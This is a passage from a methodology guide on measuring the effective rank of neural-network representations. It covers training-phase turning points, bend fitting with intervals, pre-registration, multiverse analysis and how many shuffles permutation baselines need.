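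Dividing each measured value by the random baseline at the same cut removes this effect. Suppose a layer's vector matches the baseline everywhere except at the middle cut, where its effective rank is 14. The raw curve would seem to level off between digits 4 and 6. The divided curve would show the real finding, staying at 1 except for a drop to 0.72 at digit 5. A baseline from shuffled entries works the same way.

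A matrix's dimensions can cause bends in other curves too. For example, the exact rank of a 768-unit layer's activations usually rises with each new input until there are 768 inputs, then stops rising.

### Turning points during training

Many claims about how networks learn depend on when effective rank starts to rise or fall. Li and colleagues measured it in OLMo-2 and Pythia models, using public checkpoints saved at different points in training. They ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint and took the last layer's activations at each text's last token. They computed the entropy effective rank from the squared singular values of these activations.

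The training loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank changed direction twice. It dropped quickly in a "warmup" phase while the learning rate was still increasing, grew two- to threefold in an "entropy-seeking" phase, and fell again in a "compression-seeking" phase. For Pythia, Li and colleagues link the second phase to memorising short word sequences, because the model's predictions matched the frequencies of such sequences most closely near the end of that phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly in the third phase.

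They give no rule for locating the turning points and don't state the checkpoint spacing. Their p-values for the correlation between effective rank and accuracy on a set of science questions are consistent with about 20 checkpoints per Pythia model. If these were evenly spread over Pythia's 143,000 training steps, they would be about 7,000 steps apart, and no turning point could be located more precisely than that.

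Li and colleagues also did not repeat the pre-training with other seeds, which they say was impossible with public models of this size. The error bands in their plots come from measuring different subsets of the texts, so they show that the choice of texts hardly matters, but not whether the curve from another training run would bend at the same step. The phases recur across two model families and many sizes, but the Pythia models all saw the same data in the same order, so they are not fully independent repeats.

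The number of phases is uncertain too. The larger OLMo-2 model showed further rises and falls late in training, so a different reader could divide its curve into more than three phases. A small mathematical model gives some independent support for a rise followed by a fall, but it doesn't predict the step at which a real model's effective rank changes direction. The small model went through all three phases when some tokens were much more frequent than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than tokens. Without either condition, effective rank only rose and levelled off.

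*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) defines the turning point as the step with the lowest RankMe in the first 10,000 steps. Billa trained networks of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, with three seeds for each size, on eight tasks such as sorting, addition and multiplication. Checkpoints were 100 steps apart in the first 10,000 steps, though the measurements for some sizes used fewer of them.

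| | Li and colleagues | Billa |
|---|---|---|
| Models | OLMo-2 and Pythia | six small networks, plus three Pythia models |
| Rule for the turning point | none stated | lowest value in the first 10,000 steps |
| Checkpoint spacing | not stated | 100 steps early in training (small networks) |
| Training seeds | one per model | three per size (small networks) |
| Interval for the location | none | none |

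RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. Billa reports that using fewer checkpoints can shift the measured lowest point by a few hundred steps. That is a large error for a collapse that lasts only a few hundred steps, but it barely affects the paper's main claim that the lowest point comes before the network learns a hard task. At the middle level of difficulty, the networks learned addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication between steps 2,600 and 6,900, long after the collapse. The lowest point came first in all 54 combinations of task, size and seed, although these come from only 18 training runs because each run trained on all the tasks together.

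Easier tasks leave less room for error. In one table, the expected order holds in only 89% of cases for two of the sizes, probably because the table includes the easiest versions of the hard tasks. One of these networks learned to multiply single digits by step 500, which could be before or after the lowest point. The same uncertainty applies to the comparison task, which was learned between steps 100 and 400 at the middle level.

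In Pythia, the lowest points were between steps 32 and 256. Pythia's developers saved early checkpoints only at powers of two, so a lowest value at step 64 means that the true minimum probably lies between steps 32 and 128. The timing of later events can be far more uncertain. In the largest Pythia model tested, Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 steps between the collapse and the appearance of skill at a logical deduction task. That model's accuracy was 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, so the length of the gap depends almost entirely on which accuracy counts as having the skill. The collapse is over within a few hundred steps, before a large model has learned nearly anything, so the order alone is weak evidence that the collapse and the skill are connected.

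### Averages that hide every step

Averaging the curves from several seeds can remove the change researchers want to locate. Suppose the effective rank of each of three networks drops suddenly from 60 to 30, at step 10,000 for seed A, 20,000 for seed B and 30,000 for seed C. The checkpoints are at steps 5,000, 15,000, 25,000 and 35,000.

| Step | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
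| 5,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 15,000 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 25,000 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 35,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The averages lie on a straight line, so a reader would conclude that effective rank declines steadily, although no network ever has an effective rank of 40 or 50. More frequent checkpoints would show three drops of 10 in the average, but no drop of 30. With many seeds and widely spread drops, the average would look like a smooth slope.

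We can avoid this by finding the drop in each seed's curve, then averaging the locations. Here the mean location is step 20,000, with a standard deviation of 10,000. To show the typical shape, we can also line up the curves at their drops before averaging them. But lining up curves of pure noise at their largest falls would also create a drop in the average. A safer way is to locate each drop using half of the measurement inputs, then line up and average the curves computed from the other half.

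### Testing for a bend and giving an interval

A common way to find a gradual change of slope is to fit two straight lines that meet at a bend. For effective rank $y$ at training step $t$, the model is

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\, t - \tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the bend location and $c$ is the change in slope. For each candidate $\tau$, ordinary regression gives the other three numbers, and the best $\tau$ is the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals (the differences between the measured values and the fit).

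Fitting two lines always produces a location for the bend, so the researcher also has to test whether there is one. A better fit than a single straight line isn't enough evidence, because two lines also fit a smooth curve better. If effective rank follows a perfect parabola, two lines remove 15/16 (94%) of the squared error that one line leaves, and the best $\tau$ is exactly halfway along the plotted range. Ending the plot at step 50,000 instead of 100,000 would then move the "bend" from 50,000 to 25,000.

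A fairer comparison is with a smooth curve of similar flexibility, such as a cubic polynomial, which has four adjustable numbers like the bent model. Researchers can fit both models to some stretches of checkpoints and compare how well they predict the others. They can also add realistic noise to the best smooth curve many times, fit both models to each simulated curve, and count how often the bent model fits better by at least as much as it did on the real data. Standard significance tables don't apply, because $\tau$ has no meaning when $c$ is zero.

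If a bend is well supported, the same fits give an interval for its location. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the residuals. An approximate 95% interval contains every $\tau$ whose sum of squared residuals is within $3.84\,s^2$ of the smallest. When $n$ evenly spaced checkpoints have independent errors and the bend is near the middle, the standard error of the location is about

$$\frac{4s}{|c|\sqrt{n}}$$

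With 64 checkpoints, residuals of about 2 and a slope change of 1 unit of effective rank per 1,000 steps, the standard error of the bend's location is 1,000 steps, which gives a 95% margin of about ±2,000 steps. If the slope changed by only a fifth as much, the margin would be ±10,000 steps. Errors at neighbouring checkpoints are often correlated, which makes the true margin wider. Resampling the residuals in blocks of neighbouring checkpoints accounts for this correlation.

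If a sudden drop is large compared with the noise, the checkpoints just before and after it give the interval in which it happened. A lowest point is hard to locate if the curve is flat around it. For example, if effective rank is 10 at its lowest and 10.25 at 500 steps to either side, measurement errors of 0.25 could easily move the lowest observed value by several hundred steps.

An interval from one seed describes only that training run. In the example with drops at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, each run's drop could be located to within a few hundred steps, yet the 95% margin for the mean over seeds is ±24,800 steps, so the interval would extend below step zero. With ten seeds and the same standard deviation, the margin would be ±7,200 steps.

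Claims about which event comes first need less precision if the researcher compares the two events within each run. A network that collapses late may also learn late, so the difference between the two steps can vary much less across runs than either step does.

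## Planning and reporting a measurement

Most of the choices described so far have more than one reasonable option. Researchers who choose after seeing the results can, without meaning to mislead, settle on the version with the most striking effective rank or the sharpest bend. They can guard against this by fixing the analysis in advance or running every reasonable analysis and reporting all the results.

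### How many analyses one study allows

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two training methods lead to different effective ranks. Cut-off rank and explained-variance rank can each be computed with five thresholds, while entropy effective rank and participation ratio need no threshold, which makes 12 possible measures. Each can be applied to raw, centred or standardised representations and to four matrix shapes, giving 12 × 3 × 4 = 144 combinations. A choice among 12 layers would raise this to 1,728.

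If the methods don't differ, one test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of showing a difference. With 240 independent tests, the chance of at least one such false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{240}$, or more than 99.999%.

The tests aren't independent, however, because they all use the same networks. If chance gives one group slightly flatter spectra, most of the formulas will show a difference. Two tests whose results correlate at 0.9 produce at least one false positive about 7% of the time, compared with 9.75% for two independent tests. The chance of at least one false positive across all 240 tests is therefore between 5% and near certainty, and calculating it requires knowing the correlations.

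A researcher can estimate the false-positive rate for a set of analyses by repeatedly reassigning the trained networks to the two methods at random and running every analysis each time. The estimate is the share of reassignments in which at least one analysis finds a difference. It accounts for correlations between the analyses because they all use the same reassigned networks.

Running only one analysis doesn't remove the problem if the data influenced the choice of analysis. Statisticians call this the "garden of forking paths". For example, a researcher might centre the activations after noticing that the first singular value dominates, but would have left them uncentred if it hadn't.

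*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how much such choices can matter with an earlier study that predicted how often people would re-post a social media message. With the same data and model, predictions of whether a message would get at least ten re-posts were close to 100% accurate, but predictions of the number of re-posts explained only about 35% of the variance. Few messages reach ten re-posts, so a model can be right almost every time by predicting that none will.

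### Fixing the analysis in advance

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes pre-registration as recording the hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public, time-stamped platform before the experiments begin, then following the plan as closely as possible and reporting any departures. The table shows a short plan for an invented effective-rank study.

| Item | Plan |
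|---|---|
| Claim | Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 raises effective rank by more than 5 directions |
| Network | 12-layer language model, 768 units per layer; layer 6 at the final checkpoint |
| Training seeds | 1 to 10 for each setting; seeds 101 to 103 for the pilot only |
| Inputs | Last token of each of 5,000 texts, drawn with measurement seed 1; same texts for every network |
| Preparation | Plain text; subtract column means; don't standardise |
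| Shape and order | 5,000 × 768, one row per text; no folding |
| Formula and threshold | Entropy effective rank on squared singular values; no threshold |
| Sample-size check | Repeat with 2,500 texts; call the values sample-limited if either mean changes by more than 5% |
| Baseline | Shuffle each column separately, 999 times per network; report the mean and range |
| Exclusions | Runs with a final loss above 4.0; collapsed runs stay in |
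| Decision rule | Supported if the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely above 5; not supported if entirely below 5; otherwise unresolved |

The exclusion rule matters because one collapsed run can shift a mean considerably. Someone who decides afterwards whether to exclude such a run as a failure can in effect choose which mean to report.

The pilot shows whether the decision rule can work. If the standard deviation between pilot seeds is 3, ten seeds per setting give a margin of about ±2.8, so the measured difference has to exceed about 7.8 to support the claim. If the true difference is 10, the measured difference will exceed 7.8 about 94% of the time, but only about half the time if the true difference is 7.8. *Two Routes to the Middle* (2026) warns of a similar limit for rules that require the estimate itself to cross a threshold. If the true effect is exactly at the threshold,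 the estimate falls on the wrong side half the time.

An unresolved result needs its own verdict, or researchers will be tempted to read it as a success or a failure. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses a rule with separate outcomes for a pass, a clean negative and an inconclusive test. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), the verdict on one registered comparison was "cannot be settled at this budget".

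Testing the analysis code before using it on real results also helps. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) first ran every script on positive and negative controls, and used separate seeds for designing and evaluating the experiments. For the plan above, a positive control could be two sets of artificial activations with 50 and 60 equally strong directions. A negative control could be networks from a single setting, split at random into two groups.

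Finally, readers need to know who vouches for a plan's date. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) explains that "preregistered" there means fixed and hashed in the project's own repository, not deposited with a third party. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the text, so it can prove that a plan is unaltered, but not when someone wrote it. The dates in a code repository normally come from the author's computer, so the author can set them to anything. An outside registry provides a date that the author doesn't control.

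### Trials in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use "pre-registration" for two different practices. Hofman and colleagues use it for a time-stamped plan that nobody has to approve. Others use it for a registered report, in which reviewers accept or reject the plan before the experiments begin. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposes questions that plans for language-processing studies should answer, and argues for registered reports.

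NeurIPS hosted workshops that used registered reports in 2020 and 2021. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains the papers from the first. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues explain the purpose of the second in *The pre-registration workshop*. Conferences mostly reward positive results, so negative ones go unpublished and other groups unknowingly repeat the same experiments. In a registered report, reviewers see no results, so they judge the argument and the design. Hofman and colleagues point out that registered reports are harder to organise than time-stamping, since someone has to find qualified reviewers.

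The template by Hofman and colleagues has two stages. Before training, researchers record the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. Before opening the test data, they record the final model, its seeds and any changes to the plan from the first stage. Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the template in 90-minute sessions on predicting teenage depression from survey answers. Several had to be reminded to commit to a single option. One student had planned to replace missing answers with the mean. The student later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan.

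Five of the six saw benefits in the template. But when asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, half described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result unless they fully reported doing so. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether pre-registration makes results more reliable. It does suggest that people can fill in the template without understanding its purpose.

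Lu (2026) tested measures of rank directly under registered plans in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*. An AI agent ran the experiments under Lu's direction. To pass, the main effect had to exceed the noise by three standard deviations across at least three seeds (or across resampled data where seeds didn't apply). Of 18 completed studies, 17 were negative.

One of the negative studies folded the vector that represents each token in GPT-2's vocabulary and measured the rank needed to reconstruct it. Lu predicted that rare tokens would need higher ranks, with a correlation of at least 0.65 between rank and rarity. The measured correlation was 0.016. For 94% of tokens, the rank was the highest value allowed, so there was little variation for rarity to explain. In a larger model, OPT-1.3B, all 50,272 tokens had the maximum rank, so the correlation could not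 be calculated. A pilot checking whether the ranks varied at all would have revealed the problem before registration.

Pre-registration can't prevent every data problem. In Lu's study of how attention weakens with distance, an average of 84% of the 512 positions in each text were padding, filler tokens that bring short texts up to a standard length. Removing them changed the best-fitting curve for most of the attention heads examined. In one registered check that had passed, the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.05. Padding can distort effective rank too, because thousands of nearly identical rows add one strong direction and make the rest look weaker.

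Other projects show how to handle departures from a plan:

- In *The Unreported Variable* (2026), a study of storage systems, three seeds left one registered test undecided. Five seeds met the rule, but the result doesn't count as a registered pass because the extra seeds came after the rule.
- *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) discloses that one run began 77 minutes before registration, although the plan ruled this out. No scores existed until 44 minutes after registration, so they can't have influenced the planned analysis.
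- In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), 15 runs from three seeds split almost evenly into two groups, 8 and 7, with none in between. The researchers froze a plan and repeated the experiment with 44 new seeds. Of the 220 new runs, 39 fell into one group, 173 into the other and 8 in between, so the even split had been an accident of the first three seeds.

Choosing seeds in advance prevents researchers from picking favorable ones, but the chosen seeds can still be unrepresentative by chance. *Two Routes to the Middle* committed to seeds 0, 1 and 2 for one model and later ran 16 seeds. All 16 had an average accuracy of 68.88%, while the first three averaged 69.60%, the same as the best three. If those were the best three, the chance of that was 1 in 560. The paper reports both averages.

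### Objections to pre-registration

Some researchers object that a fixed plan leaves no room for discovery. For example, nobody would have registered a test for the dip at GPT-2's layer 3 without first seeing something like it. A participant in Hofman and colleagues' study had a similar worry about an earlier analysis of language models, but then realised that the analysis was exploratory and didn't need a plan.

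A researcher can explore freely on some runs and test the resulting ideas on others. With 12 networks per setting, for example, the researcher could try all 144 analyses on two of them, register the most promising analysis, and only then look at the other ten to test it. In *Two Routes to the Middle*, the main comparisons follow registered rules, and sweeps added after the verdicts are labeled exploratory.

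A second objection is that plans can be poor. In another of Lu's studies, the registered measure was the least informative of the three, and a curve with a turning point fitted the data better than the steady trend in the plan. Lu kept the registered verdict and treated the better-fitting curve as a hypothesis to test on new data. For effective rank, a researcher could register the wrong formula and be committed to a result that doesn't answer their question. Pilot seeds reduce this risk, and the researcher can still report other formulas as exploratory results.

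Researchers can also ignore their plans. According to a PLOS blog post, Claesen and colleagues checked pre-registered papers and found 14 studies that reported analyses that weren't in the plan, only three of which disclosed it. Five studies left out some of the planned analyses, and two of those disclosed or explained it. Software might enforce a plan more strictly, but Lu's attempt failed. Lu's program was meant to block publication without an earlier plan, but it was not connected to the project's tools, and Lu found no evidence that it ever had been. When tested, it read "50K tokens" as a temperature in kelvin and found none of the claims in Lu's own paper. Readers therefore still have to compare the plan with the paper, which they can do only if the plan is public.

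Pre-registration doesn't itself require more training runs, so it is possible even for large models, where cost is the most serious objection because few groups can train one ten times. Someone with a single large model can register the layers, texts, formula and decision rule, then limit the claim to that model. A claim about a training method needs several runs whether or not the study is pre-registered, but researchers can test it on smaller models or on public sets of repeated runs such as PolyPythias. They can also pre-register a study of existing models if nobody involved has measured those models' effective ranks yet.

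### Running every defensible analysis

A pre-registered result comes from only one of the possible analyses. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compares the choices in a study to a decision tree, in which a pre-registered plan covers a single leaf. A multiverse analysis runs every analysis that the researcher can defend. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) requires firm theoretical and statistical support for inclusion, and notes that five decisions with four options each give 1,024 analyses.

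*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes a closely related method, specification-curve analysis, in which the researcher sorts the results from lowest to highest and shows which choices produced each one. Suppose network A has singular values 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and network B has only three, all equal. The table shows how much higher B's effective rank is than A's under nine analyses.

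| Analysis | Network A | Network B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off rank at 0.1 of the largest | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Explained-variance rank at 99% | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Entropy effective rank, singular values | 3.67 | 3 | −0.67 |
| Cut-off rank at 0.2 of the largest | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Explained-variance rank at 95% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Entropy effective rank, squares | 2.18 | 3 | +0.82 |
| Explained-variance rank at 90% | 2 | 3 | +1 |
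| Participation ratio | 1.69 | 3 | +1.31 |
| Stable rank | 1.34 | 3 | +1.66 |

The networks have different spectra even though the median difference is 0. A has more directions, and B spreads its energy more evenly. Analyses favour A when they give weak directions a lot of weight and B when they emphasise strong ones. This pattern is visible in the sorted list but not in any single analysis.

The share of analyses that favour a conclusion depends on which ones the researcher included, so it isn't the probability that the conclusion is true. Here, four results favour B and three favour A, but adding cut-off ranks at 0.05 and 0.01, which both give −2, would produce a majority for A. To test a whole set of results, the researcher can reassign the networks at random, as described earlier, and see how often the median difference is at least as large as the one observed.

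Critics warn that a large multiverse can overstate uncertainty, whereas selective reporting understates it. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies multiverse analysis to three problems in computational social science, cites a dispute in which Auspurg accused Ganslmeier and Vlandas of exaggerating uncertainty by including mostly inferior combinations of analysis choices. It recommends that independent experts check the list of analyses beforehand, ideally all of it. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that too many poorly justified alternatives can hide real effects, and that there is no single correct multiverse.

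Removing indefensible analyses shortens the list for effective rank. In the example with 144 analyses, folding is hard to justify for hidden units, so three of the four shapes can go. This leaves 36 analyses, or 24 if standardising makes no sense for the layer. The 36 analyses take only three decompositions per network, one for each preparation, because all the formulas and thresholds within a preparation use the same spectrum.

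A multiverse is more useful than a single plan when several formulas suit the question equally well, when the researcher has already seen the data, or when the claim is as general as "this layer is low-dimensional". A single plan works better when the question determines the analysis. For example, Nakamura's attacker wants to undo an alignment shift and also has to deal with the shared offset, so centred results would be a distraction.

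A multiverse analysis differs from the sensitivity analyses that many papers already include. According to *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), a sensitivity analysis usually shows that a specific assumption doesn't bias the result, while a multiverse shows how much the researcher's freedom of choice affects it. Lin and colleagues did a sensitivity analysis when they checked their scores at four variance thresholds. A multiverse would have combined those thresholds with different preparations and scores.

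A multiverse can also include training choices, but this takes much more compute. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) repeated a comparison of optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, across many training settings. Which optimiser did better depended heavily on the learning rate.

Researchers can register a multiverse too. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), which tests a system for spotting promising research areas early, required in advance that the system's advantage hold in each of nine variants, with one setting changed at a time. The code also had to reproduce the original results exactly before running the variants. An equivalent rule for effective rank might require one training method to have the higher mean under all 24 defensible analyses. This is a strict test, and a failure under one formula would not show that the methods are the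 same.

### What to put in a full-curve report

Readers can check a wider range of choices if researchers publish the curves behind an effective rank. A full-curve report has four parts:

| Curve | What it allows readers to check |
|---|---|
| Spectrum for each training seed | Other formulas, gaps, collapsed runs |
| Effective rank against threshold | Whether a conclusion depends on the threshold |
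| Effective rank against number of independent inputs | Whether the value has levelled off |
| The same curves for random and shuffled data | How much of the result comes from size or unit variances |

The spectra of twenty networks with 768 singular values each contain 15,360 numbers and take up only about 120 kilobytes. Readers can use them to calculate effective rank with any of the formulas and to plot it against the threshold. They can't work out how centring would have changed an uncentred spectrum, so the report needs a set of spectra for each preparation. The researcher also has to provide the curve of effective rank against the number of inputs, because calculating it requires the activations.

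Random and shuffled baselines help show how much of a low effective rank comes from unequal variances and how much from correlations between units. Suppose a layer of 768 units, measured on 5,000 inputs, has a centred entropy effective rank of 52 on squared values. A matrix of independent random numbers with the same dimensions would have an effective rank of about 711, so the sample size explains little of the gap between 768 and 52. Shuffling each column separately keeps every unit's variance but breaks the correlations between units. If the shuffled matrix has an effective rank of 450, unequal variances account for the drop from 711 to 450, and correlations account for the drop from 450 to 52. For a folded vector, the researcher would shuffle the entries instead.

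A summary number is still useful alongside the curves, because two spectra can cross several times and a decision rule needs a single difference to compare with a threshold. Garrido and colleagues could not have ranked 110 models by looking at their spectra, and Gowda and Mittal could not have inspected thousands of training runs by eye. Most readers will remember the number, so it should come with enough detail to repeat the measurement. For the invented layer, this could be: "entropy effective rank on squared singular values 52 ± 2 (95% interval, 10 training seeds; centred; 5,000 texts, one token each; column-shuffled mean 450)".

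### How many shuffles a baseline needs

A baseline with too few random repeats can make a significant result impossible. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) encountered this problem in *SteerCheck* while testing activation steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They asked whether a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B correct a mistaken user, rather than agree, had a larger effect than random vectors. For a fair comparison, they scaled every vector to change the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

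They used three families of random vectors. The first pointed in any direction, the second stayed within the eight strongest directions of the activations, and the third repeated the construction of the real vector with randomly flipped signs. For each family with $B$ random vectors, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number with an effect at least as large as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

The real vector counts as one of the $B + 1$ candidates, so the p-value cannot be zero. With 100 random vectors, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, which is just low enough to be significant in a single test at the 1% level.

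But Luo and colleagues had three tests and corrected for this with Holm's method. It multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to equal that value. Even if no random vector in any family had matched the real one, all three adjusted p-values would have been 3/101 = 0.0297, so the first screen could not have passed at the 1% level.

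Based on a simulation of statistical power, Luo and colleagues then required at least 299 random vectors per family. Holm's correction alone requires almost the same number. With 299 vectors, the lowest possible adjusted p-value is exactly 3/300 = 0.01, so getting below 0.01 takes at least 300. They used 320, which lowers the minimum to 3/321 = 0.00935.

The real vector beat all 320 random vectors in each of the first two families. In the third, four random vectors did better, giving a p-value of 5/321 = 0.0156. Because this is the largest of the three p-values, it stays at 0.0156, and the third family fails. It would have passed if at most two random vectors had done better.

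The same arithmetic applies to shuffled baselines for effective rank. With $m$ tests and a significance level of $\alpha$, an adjusted p-value below $\alpha$ requires at least $m/\alpha$ shuffles:

| Number of tests | Shuffles for the 5% level | Shuffles for the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 60 | 300 |
| 12 (one per layer of GPT-2) | 240 | 1,200 |
| 36 (three preparations per layer) | 720 | 3,600 |

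These are bare minimums, since a single shuffle that matches the real result can be enough to fail. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues used 999 random vectors per family, so even the family with the smallest p-value could have up to two matches and still pass.

Their results also show that a baseline can mislead if it keeps too much of the real data's structure. About a quarter of the sign-flipped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, and the four that beat it all had cosines above 0.80. The failed test therefore doesn't show that unrelated vectors work as well as the real one. Luo and colleagues discovered this only afterwards, so they labelled the explanation post hoc and kept the original verdict. A shuffled baseline for effective rank can have the same weakness. For example, reordering only the tokens within each text keeps all the differences between texts, so any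 low-rank structure in those differences will appear in the baseline too.

A negative result is also easier to interpret if something is known to pass the test. In the later experiment, Luo and colleagues used a vector that makes a model continue English text in French, and this vector passed the full test in both models they tried. An effective-rank study could add a known low-rank pattern to random activations and check that the test detects it.

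More shuffles in a permutation test can't make up for too few trained networks. Truong and Phan tested whether they could tell which of five networks a classifier came from. They were right in all 20 comparisons, but five networks can be matched with five labels in only 120 ways, so the p-value could not go below 1/120, or 0.0083. A permutation test comparing two training methods has a similar limit. With three seeds per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six networks, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Four seeds per method lower it to 0.029 and five to 0.008.
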